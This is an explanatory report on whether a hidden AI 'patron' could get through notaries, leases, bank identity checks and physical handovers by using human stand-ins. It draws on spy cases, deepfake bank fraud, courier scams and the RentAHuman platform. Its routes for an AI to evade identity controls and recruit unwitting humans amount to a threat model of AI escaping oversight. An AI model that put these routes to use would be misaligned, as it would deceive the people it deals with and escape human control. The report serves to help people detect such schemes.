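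Early drafts of Virginia's 2026 law would have abolished personal knowledge as a way to identify signers, but the final law did not include the change. Michigan legislators introduced a bill that would require notaries to confirm a signer's identity a second time during the call. A second check makes it harder for someone else to take the signer's place partway through, but it does nothing to stop an impostor who was there from the start.

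In June 2026, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed to software that replaces a caller's face in Zoom and Teams, and wrote that it was unclear how long the law could treat video as equivalent to presence. The comment was in a footnote to an analysis of a bill that prepares California for video notarisation, and the bill passed.

### Signing on someone else's behalf

The law often lets someone sign on behalf of a person or company that does not appear before the notary. An officer signs for a company, and a person can grant a *power of attorney*, a document that authorises an agent to sign for them. The notary identifies only the officer or agent who appears.

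California also has a procedure for a signer who cannot appear before the notary. In the handbook's example, Paul is in hospital and asks his friend Sue to watch him sign. Sue goes to a notary and swears that she knows Paul and saw him sign. She brings a second friend, whom the notary knows, to vouch for her. California does not allow this for powers of attorney, mortgages or other documents affecting real property, where fraud would be most profitable.

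All of these arrangements need a principal who can grant authority. Under section 2296 of California's Civil Code, a person with the capacity to contract may appoint an agent. Under the state's narrower Probate Code, only a natural person, meaning a human being, may grant a power of attorney. An AI system is not a person in either sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If an AI drew up a document appointing a man to sign for it, the document would give him no authority.

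A contract that an AI arranges can still be valid. If a company's owner lets an AI choose the company's premises and a director with the proper authority signs the contract, the company is bound, regardless of who chose the building. To arrange a valid contract, an AI therefore needs a person or a company to be the party to it, but that party can leave every decision to the AI.

If a man tells Dana that he is signing for Keller, she should ask to see the document that authorises him and find out who granted it. If it is a power of attorney from Keller, she still has to ask whether anyone saw Keller sign it. If the authority comes from a company, she can look up its officers and ask one of them. The man also has reason to care whether his authority is valid, because in California someone who signs a written contract for a principal without honestly believing that he has authority can be liable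 on it himself.

### A three-year lease in California

Suppose Keller tells Dana that he has rented a small laboratory in Oakland for three years, and sends her the signed lease to show that he is serious. California law requires very little physical presence to rent premises, though it sounds like something only a person with a body could do.

| Step | Signature | Notary | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
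| Viewing the premises | No | No | By custom only |
| Agreeing the lease | Required by law | No | No |
| Authorising an agent to sign it | Required by law | No | No |
| Recording the lease with the county (optional) | Required by law | Required by law | Only if the notary is in California |
| Paying the deposit and rent | No | No | No |
| Collecting the keys | By custom only | No | By custom only |

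A lease for longer than a year must be in writing and signed by the party it would be enforced against. An electronic signature is enough. If an agent signs for the tenant, the agent's authority must also be in writing. The lease needs no witness or notary, so the landlord and tenant can complete it by email.

The parties need a notary only if they want to record the lease, or a short summary of it, in the county's property records. Many tenants don't record their leases, and those who do mainly want protection against a later buyer of the building. The county recorder will want an acknowledgment, and a California notary would have to see the signer in person and take a thumbprint. The signer could instead use a notary in another state by video.

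Everything else that seems to require someone to appear in person is only customary. Landlords like to show people round, but a tenant can send a friend or rely on a video tour, and the landlord can leave the keys in a lockbox. An AI shop manager that said it had signed its lease could therefore have handled most of the paperwork, but the tenant would still have been a person or a company.

The lease Keller sent is therefore weak evidence that he even exists. Dana would learn more from the landlord, if he is willing to talk, because he may know who came to see the laboratory and whose bank account paid the deposit. She should be more cautious still if Keller asks her to sign the lease for him, because she would then be the human the landlord meets, and she would owe the rent if she signed in her own name.

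## Opening a bank account and proving identity at a counter

If Keller pays Dana 5,000 dollars a month by bank transfer, some bank should have identified whoever holds the account. Banks must ask more than notaries do, including whose money it is. But in many countries a customer can now pass the bank's checks from home, and Dana will not see the results whether or not the checks were done in person.

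### What a bank has to find out

Most countries base their rules for checking bank customers on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) sets them out in detail for Indian commercial banks. A bank must identify each customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources. It must also ask what the account is for and find out whether the customer is acting for someone else. If so, it must identify that person too. It then monitors the account for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer's business and source of money.

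US banks must obtain an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. They can compare these details with a passport or driving licence, or check them against credit files and other databases without seeing a document.

Unlike a notary, a bank therefore asks who controls the money. If a stand-in opens an account for Keller's money, he has to either tell the bank that the money is someone else's or lie. Lying to a bank about this is a crime in many countries, so he takes a bigger risk than he would by misleading Dana in a café. The bank may also question him later if he has no obvious income but receives large sums and sends them on.

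When the customer is a company, the bank must identify its *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. In India, this means anyone who owns more than 10% of the shares, capital or profits, directly or through other companies, or who controls the company in another way, such as through a right to appoint most of its directors. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, sets the general ownership threshold at 25%. If no human meets the test, an Indian bank treats a senior manager as the beneficial owner. An AI cannot be a beneficial owner because the definition covers only natural persons. Even if an AI made every decision in a company, the bank would record a human's name, though that human might do little more than sign forms.

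### Which checks still need a visit

Banks used to treat a customer they had never met as a higher risk. In March 2020 FATF published guidance on digital identity that moved away from this view. Remote identification may carry standard or even lower risk if it uses a reliable, independent digital system with suitable safeguards, according to a summary on the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. One reason, according to FATF's *Digital ID in brief*, is that such systems can reduce weaknesses in human checks. For example, a tired clerk may accept a forged passport that a chip reader would reject.

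The EU regulation does not require a visit either. A bank can verify a customer's identity with an identity document, or with an electronic identity that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" level of assurance.

The current US standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST, 2025), covers *identity proofing*, the steps an organisation takes to tie a living person to a recorded identity. NIST, the US standards agency, writes the guidelines for federal agencies, so they do not bind banks, but they are useful here because they separate what an in-person visit adds from what better documents add. The chapter *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three levels.

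| Level | Where the applicant may be | Evidence of identity | Face or fingerprint scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | One item, which may be of only fair strength | Optional |
| 2 | Anywhere | Two items, at least one of them strong, or one whose digital signature the provider can verify | Optional |
| 3 | At a site or kiosk that the provider controls, with a staff member attending | Same as level 2 | Required, and the provider keeps a sample |

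Someone can reach level 2 without showing their face to anyone, for instance by returning a code that the provider mails to a confirmed home address. NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept such letters.

Level 3 requires no better documents than level 2. It mainly adds the visit and the stored scan, which lets the provider check later that the same person has come back. The staff member also checks the applicant's face or fingers for putty or glue while taking the scan.

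This staff member may attend by video if the applicant comes to one of the provider's kiosks. A kiosk call is much harder to fake than an ordinary video call, because a fraudster can't alter the picture on his own device before sending it. He would have to tamper with the provider's camera, which NIST requires the provider to guard and inspect.

India accepts a video call from the customer's own phone. The Reserve Bank treats its video procedure "on par with face-to-face" identification if the bank follows the prescribed steps:

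1. A specially trained bank official conducts the call over the bank's own network, and the system blocks connections from outside India.
2. The official varies the questions to make sure that the video is live, and software looks for a faked face.
3. The official takes a photograph of the customer, compares it with the pictures on the identity document and the tax card, and checks the tax number against the government's database.
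4. The bank stores a recording with the time and the customer's GPS position.
5. An auditor reviews the case before the customer can use the account.

The official must also reject the application if anyone seems to be prompting the customer. This rule could catch a stand-in whom a deepfake detector would miss, but only if he needs prompting and the official notices it.

Indians can open a more limited account without video by entering a one-time password sent to the phone registered with their national identity number. The customer's deposits may not exceed 100,000 rupees (roughly 1,000 US dollars), and the bank must close the account after a year unless it identifies the customer more thoroughly.

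### Faked faces and the return to the counter

In March 2026 a Dutch court heard that a man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names (Dutch News, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). The bank asked applicants for a picture of an identity document and a selfie, and he sent doctored images of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and had to send a copy of their passport or identity card. In June, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (van Dijke, 2026) reported that a deepfake fraudster with nearly 50 accounts, apparently the same man, had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

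At a counter, he would have had to appear 46 times on the bank's cameras, with documents showing his own face. Requiring a visit would have made this bulk fraud much harder, but a patron like Keller needs only one account.

Some regulators have responded by improving remote checks. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) told banks to strengthen their deepfake detection. Banks that had already adopted such tools and related practices improved their detection of sophisticated live deepfakes by more than 95% "in number", but this figure doesn't measure how many fakes still got through. Since July 2026, Nigerian banks have had to check that a live person is applying and match the applicant's details against national databases in real time, according to TechCabal's *CBN mandates liveness checks and device limits to fight digital banking fraud*.

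In a similar move, Switzerland's regulator, FINMA (2025), proposed new rules on remote identification in December 2025, and added a compulsory check that the applicant is a living person after hearing from the industry and the public. The check has applied to online applications since early November 2026, and banks may now also accept the new state electronic identity, according to Inside IT's *Banken müssen Lebendigkeit bei Online-Anmeldung prüfen* (2026). Applicants may have to blink or move their head, or software may analyse their face without any action from them.

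From April 2027, banks in Japan that open accounts remotely will have to read the chip in the customer's identity card or driving licence, The Japan Times reports. They will no longer accept photographs or photocopies of documents, because forgeries have become too hard to detect. People without a chip can post an original document such as a residency certificate. Requiring chips is practical in Japan because about 80% of the population now hold a chip card, according to Biometric Update's *Japan outlines next phase of digital transformation in New Year message*.

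The chip's data is digitally signed, so a chip reader can detect any change a forger makes to the name or picture. But a genuine card does not show who is holding it, so the bank must also check the person's face or ask for a secret code. The Japanese police are also considering compulsory chip checks for customers who come in person, which suggests that they don't fully trust clerks' visual checks either.

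Other banks have gone back to checking customers in person. In Vietnam, customers whose face or fingerprints are not in the national population database have been unable to bank online since January 2026, and VietNamNet reports that banks told them to go to a branch. In India, several of the largest lenders, including State Bank of India, HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank, had paused fully digital account opening by December 2025. They asked new customers to visit a branch or receive a bank official at home, according to an Economic Times report relayed by caalley, a website for Indian accountants.

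The Indian banks were mainly worried about *mule accounts*, which one person opens and fraudsters use to move stolen money. caalley's *Banks tighten on-boarding with video KYC, experts explain why* (2025) describes other lenders moving to video interviews for the same reason. A visit makes it harder to open an account in a stolen name, but it does little to stop a mule who willingly brings his own papers.

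Mules open accounts in person often enough that the Bank of Russia advises banks to identify the branches where this is most likely and watch them more closely. It also suggests photographing or filming the person who opens an account. The images would not stop a mule from opening one, but they would help investigators find him later. A mule is effectively a stand-in for someone else, and banks struggle to recognise mules even with trained staff, cameras and access to government databases.

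### One identification, used for years

Once a bank has identified someone, other organisations often rely on that check. In Sweden, banks issue their customers an electronic identity called *BankID*, which most adults use to log in to public services, approve payments and sign contracts. To get one, a person needs a Swedish personal identity number and an account with a participating bank. After that, they need only a phone and a code or fingerprint to use it. Only a registered person can hold a BankID, so an AI agent that managed a café did not have one.

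Other countries build on earlier checks too. NIST lets an applicant at level 2 support a claimed identity by logging in to an existing account. Indian banks can download a customer's identity records from a central registry that other banks help to fill. Since 2022, people in Switzerland have been able to obtain, without a personal visit, a qualified electronic signature, which has the legal force of a handwritten one, according to Grant Thornton's *Digital opening of business relationships with e-ID*.

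Swiss rules treat a live video interview as face-to-face identification. For an online application without an interview, they require proof of address and either a scan of a passport chip or a payment from an account at another supervised bank, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

Suppose Keller showed his passport at a branch in Zurich in 2014. He used a payment from that account to open a second one online in 2020, and a payment from the second to open a third online in 2026. Both online applications required photographs of him and his documents. But no bank employee has met him since 2014, and the bank that opened the third account may not know that.

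GeoComply's *FATF Digital Identity Guidance*, which reproduces part of FATF's text, says that later logins give "reasonable, risk-based assurance" that the person logging in is the customer whom the bank identified earlier. This is fair as long as customers keep their phones and codes to themselves. If a customer lends them to somebody, or lets a program use them, the bank still sees a correct login.

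An AI patron might therefore never have to arrange a visit to a bank. It would need help from someone who had already made one, possibly years before the AI existed. Investigators may have to search several companies' files to find the original visit that later checks relied on and learn who made it.

Banks can ask for another visit when money leaves an account. In Hong Kong, customers can put savings into a "Money Safe" account, which they cannot access online. To withdraw the money, they have to go to a branch, or to a designated office if the bank has no branches, according to Bitdefender's *Hong Kong Launches ‘Money Safe’ In-Person Bank Checks to Curb Fraud*. The visit is meant to give scam victims time to think and a chance to talk to someone. It would also stop anyone, human or AI, who had only the customer's login. But the protection is optional, and a patron who wanted to run an account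 remotely would not choose it.

### Accounts for AI agents

Several companies began to offer bank services to AI agents in 2026. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that Meow, a financial technology firm in San Francisco, launched a service in April that lets an agent open a business account for its user. The agent can then issue cards, send money and manage invoices, according to the company's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026).

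A human still has to pass the identity check. Meow's *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* explains that the agent starts the application and verifies its email address, but receives a digital key with limited permissions only after a human beneficial owner completes the identity check. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes how a writer at a venture fund tried this with a single instruction to an AI agent. The agent worked through the application by itself until it reached the verification documents, which the writer had to approve. It then had control of a US bank account.

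In September, the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an AI agent can "hold", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The service checks the agent's identity, monitors what it does and lets the business step in. Ant also promises to cover all losses if someone tricks the agent with a malicious instruction or the agent misreads an instruction. The customer is still the business, which has human owners or managers whom a bank can identify.

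An agent's identity means something different from a person's. Ant International calls its method "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" rules for banks. It gives each agent a digital identity, certifies what the agent may do, and rates how far to trust it. This can show that a payment came from a particular authorised program, but not that a human decided to make it. PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026) describes similar trials in Hong Kong, where financial institutions are only beginning to work out how to identify agents that act for customers.

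World identifies people by scanning their irises. In October it announced a product to help businesses tell whether an agent represents an actual person, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). If Keller's agent could show proof from this product, Dana would have some evidence of existence, but not of identity or control.

The large US banks JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said within one week in October that outside AI agents may not move customers' money, although authorised services can read balances. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week.

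Such a ban works only when the bank can recognise the agent. Two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A ban also doesn't cover a customer who types in every payment himself because an AI told him to. The bank would correctly see a human making the payments, but the AI would have made the decisions.

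All of these accounts have a human or a company behind them. An AI trying to get an account without any human knowing would have to use a stolen identity, as the Dutch fraudster did. It would have a much easier time if it could persuade a human to open the account or already worked for a company that had one.

### What Keller's account proves to Dana

Suppose 5,000 dollars arrives from an account in the name of Keller at a well-known bank. Someone named Keller has probably passed an identity check, unless a fraudster used a stolen document. Dana cannot see whether that person came to a branch, joined a video call or scanned a passport at home, or how long ago the check took place. The bank will not tell her because it owes its customers confidentiality, but the police can usually obtain the file.

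She should also make sure that the name is the account holder's. With some kinds of transfer, the sender enters the name she sees, and a payment company's name may appear in place of its customer's. She can ask her bank what information came with the money. In Britain and the euro area, she could start a small payment back to the account, because banks there compare the name she enters with the name on the receiving account before the money leaves.

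The account is most useful when combined with other checks. If its name matches the passport of the man she met and the signature on the notarised agreement, that is strong evidence that all three belong to the same person. It is also better evidence of control than a meeting or a notary can give, because a bank takes its instructions from the account holder. A stand-in who opened the account himself could keep the money or stop the payments, so his principal would have to trust him.

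However, he may have handed over his login. If he has, the bank will carry out his principal's instructions and record them as his. Dana knows even less if the money comes from a company, because the transfer shows her only the company's name, although the bank should have the name of a beneficial owner on file.

A payment in cryptocurrency may involve no identity check. Exchanges that hold coins for customers usually have to identify them much as banks do. But any person or program can create a cryptocurrency address and send coins from it without proving who or what is behind it, and Dana would see only a string of letters and numbers. The recruiter who wrote to the invented Estonian surveyor offered to pay this way. If Keller offers the same, Dana can ask him to make the first payment by bank transfer from an account in his own name. He has already given her a name, so he would give up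 little of the privacy he values.

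## Handing over cash, goods or equipment

Keller might offer Dana her first 5,000 dollars in banknotes, or promise to lend her a microscope. Whether an AI could keep its promise of a loan like this depends a lot on how the microscope gets to Dana. The promise might seem harder for an AI to keep than a promise to send money, because a microscope has to be physically delivered.

In a *face-to-face handover*, someone acting for Keller meets Dana and gives her the object. She sees that person's face and can question him, so she learns about as much as she did in the café. She also learns that whoever sent him either trusts him with the object or can accept losing it.

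If Keller uses a *courier or the post*, Dana has to take delivery, but Keller may not need to send anyone. An AI agent with a payment card could order a new microscope for a shop to pack and a delivery company to bring. Dana learns what is on the label. The driver is human but probably knows nothing about Keller. But if the microscope is already in Keller's house, somebody has to pack it and hand it to the carrier.

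In a *dead drop*, one side leaves a package in a hidden place and the other collects it later. Each side needs a person to go there, but at different times, so Dana would learn only that someone who knew where she would look had been there. Hidden cash is also a strange way to fund science, so she should treat the suggestion itself as a warning.

### Robert Hanssen and the footbridge

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer, sold secrets to the Soviet KGB and then to its Russian successor. He spied for them on and off from 1985 until his arrest in 2001, largely without meeting his handlers. FBI agent Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* describes 33 packages that the handlers left for Hanssen and 22 that he left for them. They paid him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

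Hanssen made contact with the KGB in October 1985 by mailing an unsigned letter to the Virginia home of one of its officers. In a later message he told the KGB to leave his money under a corner of a wooden footbridge in a park. The two sides used strips of white tape on a nearby road sign, the *signal site*, to show that one of them was ready, had left a package or had collected it. On November 2 the KGB left $50,000 under the bridge.

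The KGB suggested a personal meeting several times. Hanssen wrote in 1987, "I will not meet abroad or here." He also kept his name from his handlers and told them he was safer if they knew little about him.

The KGB still had to send an officer to the site for every exchange, and this often went wrong. In 1986 it put a package under the wrong corner of the bridge, and Hanssen had to arrange another attempt by phone. One evening in 1988, strangers in the park kept the KGB from checking the site. Two months later an officer arrived three minutes late and saw a man, apparently Hanssen, take down the signal and drive away. An AI patron would need a human for each of these trips, but that human would not have to know what was in the package or who had sent it.

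Hanssen had much less reason than Dana to wonder who his patron was, because he had chosen the KGB. The money appeared at a place he had named in a letter to a KGB officer, so whoever left it had probably read the letter. The FBI could have intercepted the letter, but Hanssen worked there and later searched its records for signs that he was under investigation. He was also well placed to notice when the KGB acted on his information. In November 1985 the KGB recalled an officer he had exposed as an American source, although the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had exposed the same man. Such a recall is better evidence of control than a bag of cash, because only the KGB could order it.

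The drops did not protect Hanssen once the FBI suspected him. According to a second FBI affidavit, surveillance staff saw him on February 18, 2001, at a park sign used as a signal site. He and the Russians had agreed to use the nearby drop on that date every year.

### Jonathan Toebbe and the signal in Washington

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, was in a position more like Dana's, because he knew his buyer only by email. The FBI agent Van Tromp (2021) recounts in *Criminal Complaint* that Toebbe mailed Navy documents to a foreign government in April 2020 and offered to sell more. The FBI obtained the package that December and began writing to him, posing as the foreign government.

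The FBI first offered to have a "trusted friend" give Toebbe a gift in exchange for a sample. He refused to meet anyone and proposed uploading the documents and being paid in cryptocurrency. When the FBI then suggested a dead drop, he worried that someone might watch the place or record the banknotes' serial numbers. He wrote openly that he might be dealing with an adversary who had intercepted his first message.

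In April 2021 Toebbe asked for a physical signal that would prove who the buyer was, and suggested a flag on the roof of the country's building in Washington. The FBI agreed to a signal inside the main building that he could see from the street. It placed one at a site linked to the country over the last weekend of May. Toebbe saw it, wrote that he was now comfortable, and revealed that he lived near Baltimore.

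Four weeks later, he left a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich at a drop site in West Virginia while FBI agents watched. He left two more cards that summer. The FBI paid him a total of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency and arrested him and his wife in October. Both later pleaded guilty.

Toebbe's demand tested whether the buyer controlled a place. This was clever because hanging something in a government building's window is much harder than forging a letter from that government. It also required a human to put up the signal, but Toebbe only had to pass by and didn't have to meet anyone.

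But the signal showed only that the person writing to him could get something displayed there. Toebbe assumed that this person worked for the foreign state, when the buyer was actually the FBI. He overlooked the possibility that the state was cooperating with the FBI. The state's representatives had received his package before the FBI obtained it, so they may well have helped with the signal too.

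Suppose, for illustration, that Toebbe thought the buyer was equally likely to be the foreign state or the FBI, and was sure that the real state would display the signal. If the FBI had to get into the building without the state's help and had only a 5% chance of doing so, seeing the signal should have made him about 95% confident that the buyer was the state. If the state was certain to help the FBI, the signal should have left him at 50%. If he thought the state was as likely to help as not, he should have been about 66% confident, which is a poor basis for an act that could put him in prison for decades.

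He also tried to judge the buyer by the size of the payments. In a letter on the memory card he left at the second drop, he wrote that US agencies might use 10,000 or 20,000 dollars as bait but would never deliver 100,000 or more. He added that the payments so far were what an adversary would make to trap him. The FBI then paid 70,000 dollars for the next card. A patron's willingness to spend money is weak evidence of their identity if an impostor also has a large budget.

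Dana could set Keller a similar test. If he says he has an office, she could leave a sealed envelope at its reception and ask him what is inside. A correct answer would show that someone working with Keller can collect his post there, but not that Keller is human, because an employee could photograph the contents for an AI.

Dana can also look up the office's number and ask who Keller is, whereas Toebbe couldn't realistically call the embassy to ask whether it was buying submarine secrets from him. If she agrees to Keller's request to keep his name secret, she loses one of the best ways to check on him.

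### Couriers who collect cash and gold

In espionage, the recruit usually wants to avoid a meeting as much as the patron does, but many fraudsters send somebody to the victim's door to collect cash. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (June 2026) warned that couriers were collecting money in person for fake investments, mostly from older people. Scammers posing as police officers, technical support staff or grandchildren use the same method.

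Fraudsters use couriers to collect cash partly because banks have become better at stopping suspicious transfers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns Courier Cash Pickups Are Driving Crypto Scams* (2026). The fraudster tells the victim that the account has been "flagged" and offers to send a courier instead. Banks' remote checks have thus pushed some criminals back to a method that requires someone to be physically present.

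The fraudster gives the victim a password or the serial number of a dollar bill, and the courier arrives with that password or bill. WRGA's *Fake federal agents push seniors to turn savings into gold bars* (2026) describes retirees who bought gold after calls from people posing as agents of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The retirees handed the gold to couriers at restaurants after hearing a password such as "tulip".

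The password shows that the courier comes from the person on the phone, so a passing thief could not take the gold. But that person is lying about who he is, and a password he chose himself cannot reveal the lie. It may even make the victim more trusting, because the arrangement looks careful and the courier passes the test. If a man brought Dana an envelope and quoted a phrase from Keller's last email, she would know that he came from Keller but would learn nothing more about who Keller was.

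The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts about 725 complaints of gold courier scams in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million. The average loss was roughly $430,000 per complaint, compared with about $20,700 for all internet crime in the report. Victims who lose their life savings may be more likely to complain, so the true average could be lower. Still, losses this large help explain why fraudsters accept the risk and cost of sending a courier.

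Fraudsters can also get cash without sending a person to collect it, by having the victim take it to a cryptocurrency kiosk. The kiosk takes banknotes and sends digital coins to an address the fraudster supplies. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving these machines in 2025, with losses of $389 million, 58% more than the year before.

### The driver sent to a stranger's house

A courier may not know about the fraud. On March 25, 2024, William Brock, an 81-year-old man in South Charleston, Ohio, received calls from someone who claimed that a relative was in jail and demanded $12,000 for bail. While he was on the phone, Lo-Letha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, received a request through the app to pick up a package at his house. ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio* reports that she knew nothing about the scam.

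Brock thought she was one of the criminals. He held her at gunpoint, took her phone and demanded to know who had been calling him, but she could not tell him. He shot her when she tried to get back into her car and again in the struggle that followed, and she died.

Brock said he had acted in self-defence, but prosecutors said Hall was unarmed and posed no threat, according to Newsday. A jury convicted Brock of murder in January 2026. The court sentenced him to 21 years to life in prison (Court TV, *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers*, 2026). After the verdict, the prosecutor said the scammers had not been brought to justice (NTD, *83-Year-Old Convicted of Killing Ohio Uber Driver*).

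After the shooting, a detective at the house spoke to the caller, who claimed to be a police officer. She told him that the driver was in hospital, and he said he would be there in 20 minutes but never came. An app had let him send an innocent woman to a stranger's house within the hour without going there himself.

Anthony Pratkanis, a psychologist who studies fraud, told ABC News that the case was unusual and that fraudsters generally prefer payments without physical contact. The case is still the clearest warning against treating a courier as the patron's accomplice. Dana should not detain or threaten anyone who comes to her door, or expect a driver to know who Keller is. Washington DFI, the financial regulator of Washington State, tells people expecting a cash courier to keep the door shut and call the emergency number.

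### How payment has moved away from cash

Hanssen's handlers paid him in banknotes and diamonds, and he complained that he couldn't spend, store or invest much more than 100,000 dollars without attracting attention. Toebbe insisted on cryptocurrency from the start. Today, most low-level saboteurs who get paid are paid in cryptocurrency.

*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, published in January 2026 by the London defence think tank RUSI, draws on a workshop of police, journalists and researchers in Warsaw and on interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. It describes recruiters offering a few dollars for graffiti, 400 dollars for installing a camera and up to 10,000 dollars for crimes as serious as murder. They often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in western Europe. A former Polish intelligence officer estimated that money is the main motive in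 about 95% of Polish cases.

Cryptocurrency is the most common means of payment. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about 600 dollars in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. In another case, one broker paid three saboteurs working for Russian military intelligence around 1,000 dollars each in USDT, a digital coin tied to the dollar.

The recruiters in these two cases made little effort to hide the payments with special software. RUSI finds that they value speed and rely on informal middlemen for anonymity, especially small cash desks that exchange cryptocurrency for banknotes and ask for few or no documents. One workshop participant counted 15 such operators on a single street in Toronto.

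In the past, a handler had to bring cash to a drop or a meeting. Desks that exchange cryptocurrency for cash let the handler pay remotely, but the recruit has to collect the cash in person. Pavan's recruiter could pay him in Bitcoin from anywhere, but Pavan had to travel from Denmark to Poland to exchange it for cash. An AI that controlled some cryptocurrency could pay a recruit in the same way.

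Cash is still used. RUSI also describes people who carried money across borders, lawyers and other intermediaries who handled it, and transfers through acquaintances' bank accounts. The study relies partly on anonymous accounts from a workshop, so it can't show how common each method is. Co-author Kinga Redlowska says that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while cross-border legal cooperation is slow (RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026)).

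Some recruits never receive what the recruiter promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania in 2024 got a used car instead of 10,000 euros, and several other saboteurs got nothing. They had no practical way to complain, since they did not know who had hired them and could hardly sue over payment for a crime. Dana would be in a similar position if Keller stopped paying and she had only an email address for him. This is a reason to establish who he is before she does any work, even if she thinks the work is harmless.

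### Which handovers still need a body

Whether an AI patron needs a human for a handover depends on what has to move and in which direction.

| What changes hands | Body on the patron's side | Body on Dana's side |
|---|---|---|
| Money to Dana, by bank or cryptocurrency | None at the time of payment | None, unless she wants banknotes |
| New equipment to Dana | None beyond the staff of a shop and a carrier | To take delivery |
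| Banknotes or used equipment to Dana | Someone to hand over, send or leave them | To receive or collect them |
| Files from Dana | None | None |
| Banknotes from Dana | Someone to collect them, unless she uses a kiosk | To hand over or deposit them |
| Goods from Dana | Someone to collect them or receive them at an address | To hand over, send or leave them |

A patron who wants to avoid sending anyone can therefore pay Dana electronically, order her equipment from a shop and ask for her results as files. That could cover a whole year of a laboratory technician's work. The patron would find it hard to do without a human when Dana has to send back something physical, such as a sample from her laboratory. Even then, the recipient could be a storage company or another laboratory that thinks Keller is an ordinary customer.

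Dana could ask Keller to bring the microscope himself and show his passport. If he sends an assistant, she can ask for the assistant's name and employer and check them. She learns much less from a parcel, because the sender can write any return address. Hanssen used the invented names Ramon Garcia and Jim Baker, and he used a return address in "Chicago" as code for an exchange on the following Monday.

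Dana should be most careful if Keller asks her to receive and forward parcels, or to pick up an envelope from someone she has never met. People in the United States have received company laptops for North Korean workers in this way. If Dana agreed, she would provide the physical presence Keller needed, and anyone she met on his behalf would see only her.

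## How an AI could get a human to stand in for it

An AI patron has to find a person to sit in a café, visit a notary or collect a parcel for it. Hiring that person may look like ordinary business, because people book drivers, messengers and assistants every day without meeting them first. How much the person knows about their client affects which checks they can pass honestly.

### What the stand-in knows

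Some stand-ins believe they are working for an ordinary client. Lo-Letha Hall, the Uber driver in Ohio, thought she was picking up a package for a customer. An AI could hire someone like her without saying anything about itself. Such a stand-in has nothing to hide and would probably answer Dana's questions truthfully, but may know very little.

Others suspect that something is wrong, perhaps because the pay is high for the work or the client insists on secrecy, but choose not to ask. At least some of the saboteurs who took orders over Telegram without knowing the source must have wondered who they were working for.

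A third group know that their client is an AI and are willing to work for it. They can do this honestly, like a barista who tells every customer that an AI manages the café. To deceive Dana, a stand-in has to know the truth and hide it from her, so evidence that people will accept paid work from an AI doesn't show that they will lie for it.

| Check | Whose body it needs | What the stand-in must say about whom he serves |
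|---|---|---|
| Meeting without documents | Anyone's | Nothing, unless Dana asks |
| Handover of cash or goods | Anyone's | Nothing, unless Dana asks |
| Notarised signature in his own name | Anyone with an accepted identity document | Usually nothing |
| Notarised signature as Keller | A man whose documents say Keller | Usually nothing |
| Sworn statement that the money is his | Anyone with an accepted identity document | That he acts for nobody else |
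| New bank account | Anyone the bank can identify | Whether he acts for someone else |
| Return visit with a face or fingerprint scan | The person who gave the first scan | Depends on the institution |

Any of these stand-ins could pass the first three checks. Their knowledge starts to matter when somebody asks whom they work for. At a bank, a stand-in who believes Mr Keller exists would truthfully say that the money is Keller's. The bank would then have to identify Keller, and the application should fail if there is no such person. A stand-in who doubts the story would have to decide whether to repeat it. One who knows the truth could lie, or he could tell the bank that his client is a computer program, in which case he would probably be refused the account. The bank's question is therefore useful even when the stand-in is honest and doesn't know who hired him.

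If a check requires one particular person, an AI can't pass it by asking many people until someone agrees. Suppose anyone could attend a meeting, and one person in a hundred would agree to do so for a client they had never seen. If an AI asked 300 people, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if Dana insists on meeting the man whose face a bank or an earlier notary has on file, the patron can pass only if that man is already cooperating with it.

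### RentAHuman in February 2026

RentAHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 tasks publicly visible there on February 20. Customers can post a task in a web browser. Software can also post one directly, through a standard programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

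The platform gives each account an identifier that depends on how it connects, so the researchers could count the tasks from each channel. They found 204 from browsers, 52 from the programming interface and 47 from MCP. The last two are software connections, and together they accounted for 99 tasks, or about a third.

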